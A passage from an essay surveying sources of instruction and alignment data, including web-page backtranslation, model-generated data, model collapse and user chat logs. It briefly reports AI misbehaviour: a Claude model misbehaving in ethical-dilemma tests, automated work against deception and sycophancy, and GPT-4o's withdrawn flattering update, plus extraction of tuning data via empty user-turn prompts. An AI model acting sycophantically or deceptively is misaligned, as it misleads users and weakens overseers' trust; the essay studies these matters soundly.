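The final selection had 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the candidates. During training, the team added a sentence to each pair marking whether it came from the seed set or the web, so the model could learn from web text without always sounding like a web page.

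The method used no stronger model, so it isn't distillation. The final 65-billion-parameter model beat text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, in 83.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 62.7% for LIMA and 71.8% for a model tuned on 9,000 OpenAssistant pairs. Large-scale human annotation still did better. A version based on Llama 2 70B won 87.9% of the time, while Meta's own chat model, which used 1.4 million annotated examples, won 92.7%.

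Adding more training pairs improved the model only when the pairs had passed the selection step. With selected pairs, the win rate rose roughly in line with the logarithm of their number, and it was still rising at 40,000. Li and colleagues contrast this result with the superficial alignment hypothesis, although LIMA's plateau came from adding more answers of a single kind.

But the web pairs did no better than the seed pairs when used alone. Adding them to the seed pairs improved the answers to 41 of 251 test prompts on which a model trained only on the seeds had failed, and 30 of those 41 were requests for information or advice. The model trained on both still couldn't handle requests for unusual formats, such as pictures made of text characters. The team hadn't deliberately included examples of refusals. The model tended to be cautious on 30 sensitive prompts, but that is too few to establish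 much about safety.

### One web page from start to finish

Few web pages make good responses as they stand, so Nguyen and colleagues added a rewriting step, which they call back-and-forth translation. They first repeated the procedure with Llama 2 70B and Dolma, a free corpus of web text. Then they gave each page and its new request to Llama 2 70B Chat and asked it to rewrite the page as a direct answer, copying text where possible and trying not to add facts.

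One of the pages is an archive of blog posts tagged "András Schiff", after the pianist. It opens with congratulations to the conductor Bernard Haitink on an award and news of his return to Chicago in April 2016. It then describes the Chicago Symphony Orchestra's first trip to the Soviet Union and Hungary, in November 1990. On that trip, the orchestra recorded Bruckner's Eighth Symphony in Leningrad and Mahler's Fifth during a stop in Vienna.

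The reversed model wrote a question about when the orchestra first toured Russia and Eastern Europe, and whether it made any recordings on the way. The question fits only part of the page, and the rating model gave the pair 1 out of 5, so the filter would have discarded it. The team also tried rewriting pages without filtering them.

The rewritten answer is a better response than the page was, but it is still not good. It begins with the tour's date and conductor, then lists both recordings with their producers and engineers. It then adds a whole paragraph congratulating Haitink, even though the prompt asked for no extraneous information.

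For comparison, the team had the same model answer the question without seeing the page. It dated the tour to 1971 and described recordings of Tchaikovsky and Shostakovich, including one that it said had won a Grammy. Here, the page supplied facts the model didn't have, and a developer who trained another model on the answer written without it would have been teaching that model to state falsehoods confidently.

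Rewriting can also introduce falsehoods. Another page, as the paper prints it, is a single sentence in which Apple announces that it has completed its purchase of the music app Shazam. The reversed model requested a press release about the purchase, and the pair scored 5 out of 5. The rewritten version is nine paragraphs long and includes quotations attributed to the chief executives of both companies that don't appear in the source. The filter couldn't catch this because it rates pairs before the rewriting. Training on invented quotations from real people is a bad way to teach a model honesty, though one example can't show how often this happens.

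### Is the document worth keeping?

If a strong model writes the final answer, the web page may contribute little. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by tuning Llama 2 70B on several versions of the data. The table gives the tuned models' win rates against text-davinci-003.

| Training data | Pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web text, filtered | 51,200 | 87.4% |
| Web text, rewritten without filtering | 51,200 | 90.5% |
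| Web text, filtered and rewritten | 51,200 | 91.7% |
| Web text, filtered and rewritten | 25,600 | 90.2% |
| Same requests as above, answered without the web text | 25,600 | 87.6% |

Rewriting helped more than filtering, and rewriting web text beat answering the same requests from memory by 2.6 points. The difference nearly vanished (17.9% against 17.8%) on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with those of a much stronger model and corrects for length. Nguyen and colleagues put less weight on the AlpacaEval 2.0 scores because most of the data sets they tried scored about the same. Still, it's hard to be confident that the documents made the model more helpful. They may have made it more accurate, but neither benchmark checks facts carefully.

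The quality of the rewriter also matters. In smaller experiments, Nguyen and colleagues got worse results when they replaced Llama 2 70B Chat with a 7-billion-parameter version or with a model tuned only on the 3,200 seed pairs. Some of what the new model learns about how to answer must therefore come from the alignment training Meta had already given Llama 2 70B Chat.

Jiang and colleagues rely even more on a strong model. Their method, WebR, uses two-thirds of its web pages as part of the request. The model generates a task that a person might want done with the page, such as writing a 200-word summary with headings, and then does it. For the other third, the model infers a question that the page could answer, answers it without the page, and then revises the answer using the page.

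They compared WebR with earlier methods, using the same web pages and the same Llama 3 70B model to write the data. They then tuned Llama 3 8B on 100,000 pairs from each method. The first column of scores is the average described earlier, and the second is the share of IFEval requests for which the model met every constraint.

| Method | Average | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 7.3 | 16.3% |
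| Extract pairs that are already on the page | 10.0 | 19.0% |
| Write a request and use the page as the response | 13.7 | 26.9% |
| Write both the request and the response from the page | 20.8 | 36.6% |
| WebR | 28.2 | 41.4% |

Extraction did worst partly because it was applied to ordinary pages, which rarely contain pairs, whereas Yue and colleagues had first searched the web for pages that contained them. The rest of the table suggests that methods score higher on these benchmarks when they give the model more freedom to write the response.

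One of the team's own tests complicates this. They removed the last revision for the pages used as answers, so the model wrote those responses entirely from memory. AlpacaEval fell from 34.2% to 31.6% and MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by about a point, but IFEval rose slightly, from 43.6% to 44.7%. Revising answers against a source therefore seems to help with content but not with following constraints. This isn't surprising, since a web page contains facts but not the user's constraints, such as a word limit.

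WebR's scores rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of pairs, up to 100,000. Each doubling therefore gives the same gain, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 pairs helps as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000. The whole set written by GPT-4o-mini cost only $38.57. Combining it with the 100,000 older requests that GPT-4o-mini had answered raised the average score from 33.7 to 36.4. Using half of each set, for a total of 100,000 pairs, still reached 35.6, so most of the improvement came from mixing two kinds of data rather than from having more of it.

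### A million requests grounded in documents

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, used documents mainly to generate better requests. They started with 1.92 million conversations from existing datasets, cut them to 690,000 by removing near-duplicates and other noise, and kept the 29,000 requests that met all seven of their criteria for being challenging. For each of these, they searched the web for a relevant page and had a model imagine who might have made the request and why. They then used these examples to guide a model through the reverse process, in which it took a new web page, imagined a user with a motive, and wrote that user's request. The resulting dataset, SynthQuestions, has a million requests.

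This data is close to being model-generated. Every item has a human-written source, but the source is mostly background for the request, and a Llama 3 model appears to have written the responses.

The documents nevertheless seem to make a difference. Zhu and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests from examples alone, without documents or imagined users. Llama 3 8B scored about 10.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on these, and 15.6% after training on 100,000 requests from SynthQuestions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its scores were about 45% and 58% respectively. Because this comparison removes the documents and the imagined users together, we can't separate their effects. But leaving out only the mathematics and programming documents cut the GSM8K score to 50% and barely changed the AlpacaEval score, so the kind of document affects which skills improve.

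With all one million requests, the model's AlpacaEval score reached about 19%, so ten times as much data added only 3 or 4 points. The model trained on these rewritten documents met IFEval's constraints 57% of the time, compared with 74% for Meta's own Llama 3 8B Instruct. Meta used more data and also trained on preferences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of human examples. Zhu and colleagues also warn that they haven't checked the dataset for hallucinations.

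### A billion pairs from ordinary pretraining text

*FineInstructions* applies the idea at the scale of pretraining. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) collected about 21.5 million requests that people had written, mostly on Stack Exchange and Reddit and in search engines. They removed harmful requests and those that overlapped with benchmarks, then had a small model turn the remaining 18 million into templates by replacing specific details with blanks. For example, "What effects does diabetes have?" would become "What effects does [a medical or psychological condition] have?"

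For each template, the model also described the kind of document that could fill the blanks and answer the request. A retrieval system compared these descriptions with pretraining documents and found up to six suitable templates for each document, covering different parts of the text. Another small model filled in the blanks and composed an answer. At least 80% of the answer had to be copied from the document, and the model could mark a passage for copying by writing only its opening and closing words. A judge model then rated the pairs from 1 to 5, and the team kept those that scored at least 4.

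In one case, the source was a message to a mailing list for insulin pump users, in which the writer refuses to floss five times a day. The pipeline matched it with the template above and produced an answer about diabetes and gum disease that copied a misspelt medical term from the message. Copying from the source helps prevent made-up content, but it also preserves the source's errors.

The method produced about 1.08 billion pairs from a corpus of about 300 billion tokens. Patel and colleagues then pretrained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on these pairs alone and compared them with models trained on the same number of tokens from the original documents. They repeated the comparison with a smaller corpus of 23 billion tokens. MixEval combines questions from existing academic tests, and MT-Bench-101 grades answers to everyday requests out of 10.

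| Training data | MixEval | MT-Bench-101 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 billion tokens, original documents | 17.8% | 1.9 |
| 23 billion tokens, FineInstructions | 31.7% | 2.8 |
| 300 billion tokens, original documents | 24.0% | 3.5 |
| 300 billion tokens, other question-and-answer rewriting | 27.1% | 3.4 |
| 300 billion tokens, FineInstructions | 33.0% | 3.9 |

In 63.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons, the judge preferred the FineInstructions model to the one trained on the original 300 billion tokens. Models with 300 million and 7 billion parameters gave similar results on MixEval, but at 7 billion the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 59.0% and the MT-Bench-101 scores were nearly equal.

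These differences are large, but they don't show that developers should replace pretraining documents with pairs, because the models were tested straight after pretraining, when only one had been trained to answer requests. A developer would normally tune the model trained on documents to follow instructions before using it, and that might remove much of the gap. The comparison with other rewritten question-and-answer data is fairer, and there the advantage on MixEval was 6 points instead of 9.

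The MixEval results also suggest that the model learned more about answering than about the world. With 300 billion tokens, the score on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, rose from 20.4% to 20.9%, while the score on DROP, which asks questions about a passage it provides, rose from 13.6% to 38.0%. This may be good for alignment, since the gain is more in using what the user provides than in knowledge. Patel and colleagues concede that ordinary pretraining probably produces a better predictor of text. Their pairs also contain very little mathematics (0.58%) or code (0.25%).

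### Compared with repetition

FineInstructions offers only indirect evidence on whether a developer with limited text should repeat it or rewrite it. In the experiments with 23 billion tokens, every model trained for four epochs, so the rewritten and original text were repeated equally often. The result shows that rewriting and repetition work together, but not what a developer would gain from replacing the later epochs with fresh rewrites.

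A model trained for four epochs on 23 billion rewritten tokens, or 92 billion tokens in total, scored 31.7% on MixEval, while a model trained once on 300 billion original tokens scored 24.0%. On MT-Bench-101, the model trained on rewritten text scored lower, at 2.8 against 3.5. The two corpora drew on different sources, so neither difference is purely an effect of rewriting. But if rewriting were a general substitute for more text, the model trained on rewritten text should have scored higher on both benchmarks.

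Sheikh's comparison of repeated and varied solutions is more direct and favoured rewriting, but it tested only how well a skill survived later training. It also used mathematics problems, where a program can check each new version. A rewritten refusal or letter of condolence could be worse than the original, and repeating a good original avoids that risk.

### Is this reuse?

The claim's conclusion is that further alignment gains must come from reusing existing examples. Giving old requests new answers is reuse in this sense. Backtranslation and FineInstructions mostly aren't, because the documents they use weren't examples of following instructions until they were paired with requests. They reuse text that developers have probably already pretrained on, but the pairs are new. If this also counts as reuse, the conclusion is easier to defend but no longer implies much of a shortage.

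FineInstructions made over a billion pairs, while the largest collection of ready-made pairs, WebFAQ 2.0, has 198 million, including near-duplicates. FineInstructions drew on about 300 billion tokens, a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock of public text. The number of potential pairs is limited mainly by how many good documents there are and how well a model can convert them. Li and colleagues' method, for example, kept only one segment in twelve.

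Variety grows much more slowly. The billion pairs use 4.3 million different templates, far more variety than FLAN's 1,836 tasks. But Patel and colleagues found that the number of templates in use rises roughly as the number of documents to the power of 0.24, so ten times as many documents would yield only about 1.7 times as many templates. Most of the additional pairs would contain familiar kinds of question about new subjects.

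Some behaviours will be scarce however many documents a developer converts. FineInstructions removes harmful requests at the start, so its templates can't teach a model to recognise and decline them. It also keeps a pair only if the document answers the request, so the model sees hundreds of millions of answers and hardly any admissions of not knowing. A developer could add examples of this by deliberately pairing documents with questions they can't answer. But the web has little good text to copy for refusals, so a person or a model would have to write those from scratch.

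## Instruction data generated by models

The claim's fourth premise is that no other source can replace instruction-following data from the web. The most obvious alternative is a model, since a developer who lacks good refusals can ask one to write some. Researchers have generated data this way since 2022, but they still disagree about whether it adds anything that people hadn't already supplied.

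### Self-Instruct

*Self-Instruct* began with 175 tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote, each with an instruction and one worked instance. The generator was GPT-3, which at that point had only been through pretraining. The procedure ran in a loop:

1. A program drew eight instructions from the pool, normally six by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones.
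2. GPT-3 judged whether each new instruction was a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
3. For most tasks, GPT-3 wrote an input and then the output. For classification tasks, it chose the answer first and wrote an input to fit. Otherwise it favoured one answer. For a task about spotting grammar errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences.
4. Filters removed instructions whose wording overlapped too much with existing ones, and those that mentioned things like images. The rest joined the pool.

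This produced 52,445 instructions with about 82,000 instances. One of the researchers checked 200 of them and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct. Everything was right in 54% of cases.

Training on this flawed data still raised GPT-3's score for overlap with reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 unseen language tasks. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained on human annotations, scored 40.8.

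*Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (Wang, 2025), a thesis by one of Self-Instruct's creators, reports that human ratings of the tuned model nearly levelled off after 16,000 instructions. Replacing the outputs in the data with ones from a later version of InstructGPT improved the results by another 10%.

### Stronger teachers, harder requests and an empty turn

Other projects generated instruction data with a model stronger than the one being trained. Alpaca, which LIMA compared with its own dataset, used the same approach with one of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models.

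*WizardLM* (2023) used ChatGPT to make each Alpaca instruction harder, for example by adding a constraint or requiring more steps of reasoning. "How do I descale a kettle?" might become a question about descaling one without vinegar in under ten minutes. Sometimes ChatGPT instead wrote a rarer request on a related subject. Four rounds turned 52,000 instructions into 250,000. People designed the rewriting rules for *WizardLM*, while *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) had a model design them.

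When each model had 70,000 training examples, annotators preferred the one trained on the harder instructions to Vicuna, which had learned from people's conversations with ChatGPT. Its win rate was 12.4 points higher than Vicuna's on a test the WizardLM team built to include difficult requests, but only 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's own test. Nguyen and colleagues later found that human-written requests worked better than model-written ones, so the advantage may depend on how hard the test is.

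WizardLM's filter treated a response as a failure if it contained the word "sorry" and had fewer than 80 words. This rule also covers many polite refusals and admissions of not knowing, which is an awkward side effect for alignment.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, used no starting examples. A chat model receives each request between fixed markers for the start and end of the user's turn. Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3 only the opening marker. Because the model continues whatever text it gets, it wrote a plausible user request. They then submitted that request between both markers and recorded the answer.

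Magpie collected 4 million model-generated instructions. Llama 3 8B, tuned on Magpie data alone, beat Meta's official chat version on AlpacaEval 2.0, although Meta had tuned that version on over 10 million examples. More than half of the Magpie instructions were requests for information. Under 1% of the data was potentially harmful, so it probably contains few refusals for a model to learn from.

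No one seems to have published the share of model-generated data in the open instruction sets of 2025 and 2026. The share would depend on whether one counts requests or responses, because a WildChat conversation has a human request and a ChatGPT response. Only about a ninth of the requests in Dolci's preference data came from chat collections, but people may have written some of the others too.

### The argument that generation adds nothing

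One objection in principle to these methods is that generated examples can't contain anything about good behaviour that people didn't put in earlier, because a model's outputs depend on its training, its prompt and chance, and a filter can only remove some of those outputs.

Information theory has a precise version of this argument, called the data processing inequality. Let *H* stand for how people want a model to behave, *M* for the trained model, and *S* for the examples it generates. If *S* depends on *H* only through *M*, then

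$$I(H;S) \le I(H;M)$$

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. The examples can't reveal more about what people want than the model that wrote them does.

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't imply that training on the examples is useless. For one thing, the model being trained may not be the one that generated them. A weak model can learn a lot from a strong one, as the 10% improvement from InstructGPT's outputs shows, though this doesn't help a developer who already has the best model.

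A model does not necessarily act on all the information it contains. GPT-3 improved greatly when trained on its own outputs, although most of what it needed must already have been in the model. Hewitt and colleagues' experiments suggest that it mainly had to learn to answer requests instead of continuing them. Gains of this kind should run out once the model answers reliably, which may be why Self-Instruct's gains levelled off so early.

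The inequality also no longer applies if information about *H* comes from another source. A person who picks the best of eight answers adds at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. That is very little compared with the length of an answer, but it can be the information the model lacked. Prompts can also add outside information, as Self-Instruct's 175 human-written tasks did.

When a model chooses among its own answers, the choice adds no outside information. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, had Llama 3 70B write three answers to each request and choose the best. Its average over four benchmarks was 39.06 after training on the chosen answers and 38.81 after training on a single unfiltered answer per request, a difference so small that it could easily be noise.

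The argument implies a limit on what a closed loop can achieve, but it doesn't rule out gains when something outside the loop judges the results.

### Checkers, principles and human choices

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies linear regression models that are retrained on synthetic data after a verifier, either a person or a model, discards poor examples. The paper proves that this filtering can improve the model, but only under certain conditions, because it involves a trade-off between bias and variance. Roughly, a verifier reduces random errors but can introduce its own systematic ones. For example, a verifier that favors confident answers would pass that preference on to a language model trained on the examples it keeps.

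Alignment targets differ in how well anyone can check them:

| Target | Possible check | Who or what can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to a word limit | Count the words | A program |
| Admitting uncertainty | Compare stated confidence with the correct answer | A program, for questions with known answers |
| Not giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Ask again without the belief and compare | A program or a model |
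| Not inventing facts about a document | Compare each claim with the document | A model or a person |
| Refusing a disguised harmful request | Compare the response with a written policy | A model or a person |
| Writing a good letter of condolence | No fixed standard | A person |

When a program can't check a response, developers can write down the principles that a good one should follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an example in *Teaching Claude Why*. One of its models sometimes misbehaved in test scenarios where the AI itself faced an ethical dilemma. Anthropic tried training on similar synthetic scenarios, and also on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice in line with Anthropic's written constitution for Claude. Three million tokens of these conversations brought the same improvement as a set of the similar scenarios 28 times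 larger.

This suggests that the content of the examples mattered much more than their number. But the two sets differed in their scenarios as well as in their use of the constitution, so the written principles may not explain the whole effect. The behaviour of released Claude models is even weaker evidence, because Anthropic changed other parts of its safety training over the same period.

Human preference labels are expensive, so it helps to know which comparisons need them. To find out, Wang collected 10,461 comparisons between pairs of responses, each labeled by four crowdworkers and by GPT-4, and trained reward models on 200 different mixtures of the human and GPT-4 labels. Reward models trained on mixtures chosen using these results beat those trained on human labels alone, GPT-4 labels alone, or a random mixture with the same number of human labels.

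On other data sets, the chosen mixtures beat the original labels by 7 to 13 points on RewardBench, a test of reward models, but by at most 3 points on average on general benchmarks. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to how much the mixtures help, because the method had learned to predict RewardBench scores.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the most direct recent test of generated data on alignment. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They worked on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each attempt, an agent proposed a training method and data, trained a model for about 30 minutes, and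 received its scores on several benchmarks.

A monitor rejected any method that used a larger model to write the training data, so the agents couldn't distil Claude's behaviour. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 94% used data that a program built from templates, 88% used public data sets, and 74% used the target model's own outputs. About half combined all three.

A model can learn to be less sycophantic from its own outputs. Suppose a template is used to write two versions of a question, one plain and one with a user's wrong opinion attached. The model's answer to the plain version becomes the training target for the other. The model wrote the whole answer, but the pairing adds a judgement that a user's opinion shouldn't change the facts. About 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

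For every failure, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. But another experiment, on sycophancy, suggests that the data accounts for only part of the improvement. Chen and colleagues restricted what the agents could change and measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the agents closed.

| What the agents could use | Gap closed |
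|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning on unchanged public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary instruction tuning on any permitted data, including the model's own outputs | 4.5% |
| The same freedom over data, plus training to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

The freedom to generate data didn't help under ordinary instruction tuning, and seemed to help only with a different training objective. Each row comes from a single search on one small model, so the difference between the first two rows could be due to chance.

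The better methods didn't use more data, either. The typical training set had about 300 to 2,800 examples, depending on the failure, and for seven of the ten failures, training set size barely correlated with the score. Chen and colleagues rightly note that this doesn't show how adding data to a fixed method would affect its score.

Making a model safer on one measure may also have made it worse at following instructions. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error for a test of 200 prompts, so the methods passed the study's check on general capability, but it is hard to attribute all ten drops to chance.

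In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This version had some alignment training but lacked most of what Anthropic normally gives its models. The best data set had about 2,400 examples, built from templates and public data. Training on it closed 65% of the gap on an audit in which a model generates difficult scenarios, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

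That figure doesn't include the search, in which the agent tried more than 50 solutions and used the audit's scores to improve them. Much of the information therefore came from the audit rather than from the final 2,400 examples. Because the same audit was used to choose the winning solution and measure its success, the 65% probably overstates that success somewhat. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning. Still, for failures that developers can measure, the supply of web examples doesn't look like the main constraint.

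### Distillation as recycling

In Magpie, a tuned model writes realistic requests, which is puzzling because the request's tokens usually don't count toward the loss in instruction tuning. Xu and colleagues guessed that the model had memorised something about the requests in its training data.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this on OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They prompted the 13-billion-parameter version with the marker that opens a user's turn, collected a million outputs, and searched the tuning data for the closest match to each.

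In one case, the model produced a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with the same question, correct answer and garbled explanation as a training example. Only the wrong options and a few words differed. The two texts scored 0.70 for similarity of characters, below the usual threshold of 0.9 for memorisation, but 0.99 for similarity of meaning. Barbero and colleagues estimate that matching characters misses at least nine-tenths of the training data that can be recovered from the model's output.

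They then tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on about 930,000 extracted examples that another model had filtered. On most tests, it did about as well as a copy tuned on the original data. It did better on GSM8K, a math test (78.5% against 73.8%), but worse on IFEval, which tests instruction following (50.3% against 66.2%). The researchers suspect that the extracted set had too few examples of precise instructions.

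Models can also repeat the problems they were trained on during reinforcement learning. Barbero and colleagues found exact copies of training problems in the outputs of Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained on mathematics. This surprised them, because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't directly train the model to reproduce the questions.

Ding and Wang, who also sampled requests from an empty user turn, state that their method can't extract exact training data. But they used Llama 3, whose tuning data is private, so they couldn't check the outputs against it. The results for OLMo 2 make their claim hard to accept.

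This is the best evidence for the conclusion about reuse. If Llama 3 repeats its training data as OLMo 2 does, some of Magpie's 4 million generated requests are close copies of examples that Meta already had. Anyone who trains on those copies would be indirectly reusing Meta's data. The set would add fewer than 4 million new examples to the world's supply, and Meta would gain little from training on it.

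Magpie's recycling of Meta's paid annotations doesn't show that the web has run out of instruction data, because those annotations were never on the web. Recycling also doesn't explain Self-Instruct's data, because the model that generated it had no instruction-tuning data to repeat. Nobody outside Meta can measure how much of Magpie's data is copied from the annotations.

### Narrower data and inherited errors

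Generated data tends to cover common requests well and rare ones badly. Xu and colleagues observe that the data usually becomes less diverse as the dataset grows, and Wang expects Self-Instruct to help most with tasks that are frequent in the pretraining text. Filtering out similarly worded instructions only partly solves this, because a model can generate the same request in many wordings.

The generator's mistakes also carry over to the model trained on its data. Nearly half of the Self-Instruct sample had some fault, and Wang warns that repeated rounds could amplify social stereotypes. A slightly condescending answer to a question about someone's religion is harder to catch than a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and a model trained on thousands of condescending answers would learn that tone.

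### Model collapse

The most dramatic warning about generated data is that models trained on it will deteriorate until they are useless, which researchers call model collapse. In the basic experiment, a first model learns from human data and generates a data set, a second model learns from that set and generates another, and so on. If rare cases happen to be missing from one set, the next model doesn't learn them, so they seldom reappear in later sets. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable if the later models get no human data, and notes that the loop can also consist of repeated fine-tuning.

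*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version of this for data that follows a bell curve in several dimensions. It measures the distance between the original distribution and the latest model's on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After *T* generations, the expected distance is at least

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{T^2 d}{128\,\pi\, n}\right)$$

where *d* is the effective number of dimensions and *n* the smallest number of samples in a generation. With 100 dimensions and 1,000 samples, this guarantees a distance of only 0.02 after 10 generations but 0.92 after 100.

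The proof assumes that each generation's data replaces all earlier data. Developers have little reason to do that, since they can keep their human examples and add generated ones. According to *The Deterministic Horizon*, keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of both sides, reports a proof that adding generated text to the original human text limits how far models can drift, along with experiments that support it.

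The same survey also reports a seemingly contradictory result, that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving further. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a model could improve with generated data and still count as collapsed.

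A developer who has run out of human examples can't get more natural data, so the relevant comparison is between human and generated examples together and the human examples alone. Adding Self-Instruct's data to a large set of human-written tasks raised GPT-3's score on unseen tasks from 49.5 to 51.6. This result comes from a single round, so it doesn't show whether the gains would continue over repeated rounds. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites work that finds limits to self-improvement, and even reversals, when models keep training on their own outputs.

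*SynthSentry* also points out that the known remedies assume that developers control the training loop, know which model generated the data, or have reliable labels. A company that generates its own examples can meet these conditions, but one that collects web pages may not know which ones a model wrote. Paying people for new examples doesn't guarantee human data either, because model-written text has already turned up in crowdsourced annotators' work.

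## New data from users, paid experts and checkable tasks

Developers can also get data from sources other than models and the public web. People type billions of requests into chatbots every day, AI companies pay specialists to write and grade answers, and in reinforcement learning a test can replace a written response. If these sources can supply what the web lacks, the claim's fourth premise is false. But they supply different parts of an example, and few developers have access to all of them.

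### Requests from users

WildChat is the best-known public collection of real requests. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their conversations, and in about a year they gathered a million conversations with 2.5 million turns in total. The conversations are in 68 languages, according to *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024).

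A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, and its licence allows reuse with attribution. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot habits develop, kept 2.5 million of the WildChat-4.8M conversations after cleaning. The later months contain huge spikes in activity that mostly didn't look like conversation, so the study used only chats from before September 2024. It also analysed logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which can't be released.

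LMSYS-Chat-1M is about as large as the original WildChat. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), it contains conversations with 25 models that people held through a demo of the Vicuna model and on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. Both datasets have unusual concentrations of certain topics. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing them, found a cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

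The private logs are far larger. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Google's Gemini app and Meta AI each have at least a billion monthly users, although TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* ("A global phenomenon. Over a billion every week") cautions against comparing monthly figures with weekly ones.

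ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news report, gives a company figure of more than 3 billion across all plans, including business accounts. PPC Land's *chatgpt usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth* reports that weekly message volume grew more than sixfold in the year to July 2025, so the number today is probably higher.

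WildChat has about 2.5 turns per conversation. If ChatGPT's conversations are similar, its 2.5 billion messages a day make up about a billion conversations, each with an opening request. Many of those requests will be near-copies of others, or make no sense without an attached file. If only one in 100 is both usable and new, that leaves roughly 10 million a day, enough to overtake the public datasets CCQA, with 55 million unique pairs, in six days and WebFAQ 2.0, with 198 million pairs, in twenty. The one-in-100 rate is a guess, but even at one in 10,000, ChatGPT would collect over 36 million usable new requests a year.

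These requests also differ in topic from WebFAQ 2.0, which is mostly about travel, products and services. Practical advice accounts for 28.1% of ChatGPT requests, writing for 21% and coding for 4.6% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*).

Whether a company may train on a conversation depends on its terms. In 2025, OpenAI could train on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, and Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement for Claude that autumn. Neither trained on business customers' data by default. Companies revise these terms often, but they face strong commercial pressure not to train on business data. Forethought says the winning pitch to companies is a promise never to train on their data.

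### Why a request is only half an example

A chatbot wrote the responses in a chat log. In WildChat they came mostly from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, as *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) notes, so training on those pairs unchanged distills models that are several generations old. A company with its own logs has newer responses, but its current model wrote them, so imitating all of them would mostly teach the next model to behave like the current one, including its mistakes. Instruction tuning usually trains a model only on the responses, so even ten million requests without good responses can't be used for it until someone answers them.

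Users sometimes judge the responses they get. Suppose a woman asks for a 100-word cover letter, gets 180 words, and types "too long". The log then contains a request, a bad response and the reason it was bad. It doesn't contain a good 100-word letter unless the next attempt succeeds and she shows that she is happy with it.

Users can only complain about what they notice. Anyone can see that a letter is too long, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually can't tell that the answer is invented. Users may also reward a model for pleasing them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter people excessively. The company later said that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. It would be a mistake to treat user approval as a measure of alignment, particularly of honesty.

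Logs are more promising as a source of harmful requests, which developers need to teach models to refuse. Of the chat collections that Zhao and colleagues compared, WildChat had the richest variety of potentially toxic uses. Real users wrote these requests in their own words, and it would be hard for developers to invent them all. Developers still need another source for the refusals.

### Paying people who know the answer

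Specialists can supply some of the missing data. Forethought describes how data-labelling companies such as Scale AI have moved from crowd workers to credentialed experts, who write demonstrations and build reinforcement learning environments.

Paid experts can supply the steps that finished work leaves out. In financial modelling, for example, a developer may have plenty of completed spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst built them. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples, in an effort called Project Mercury.

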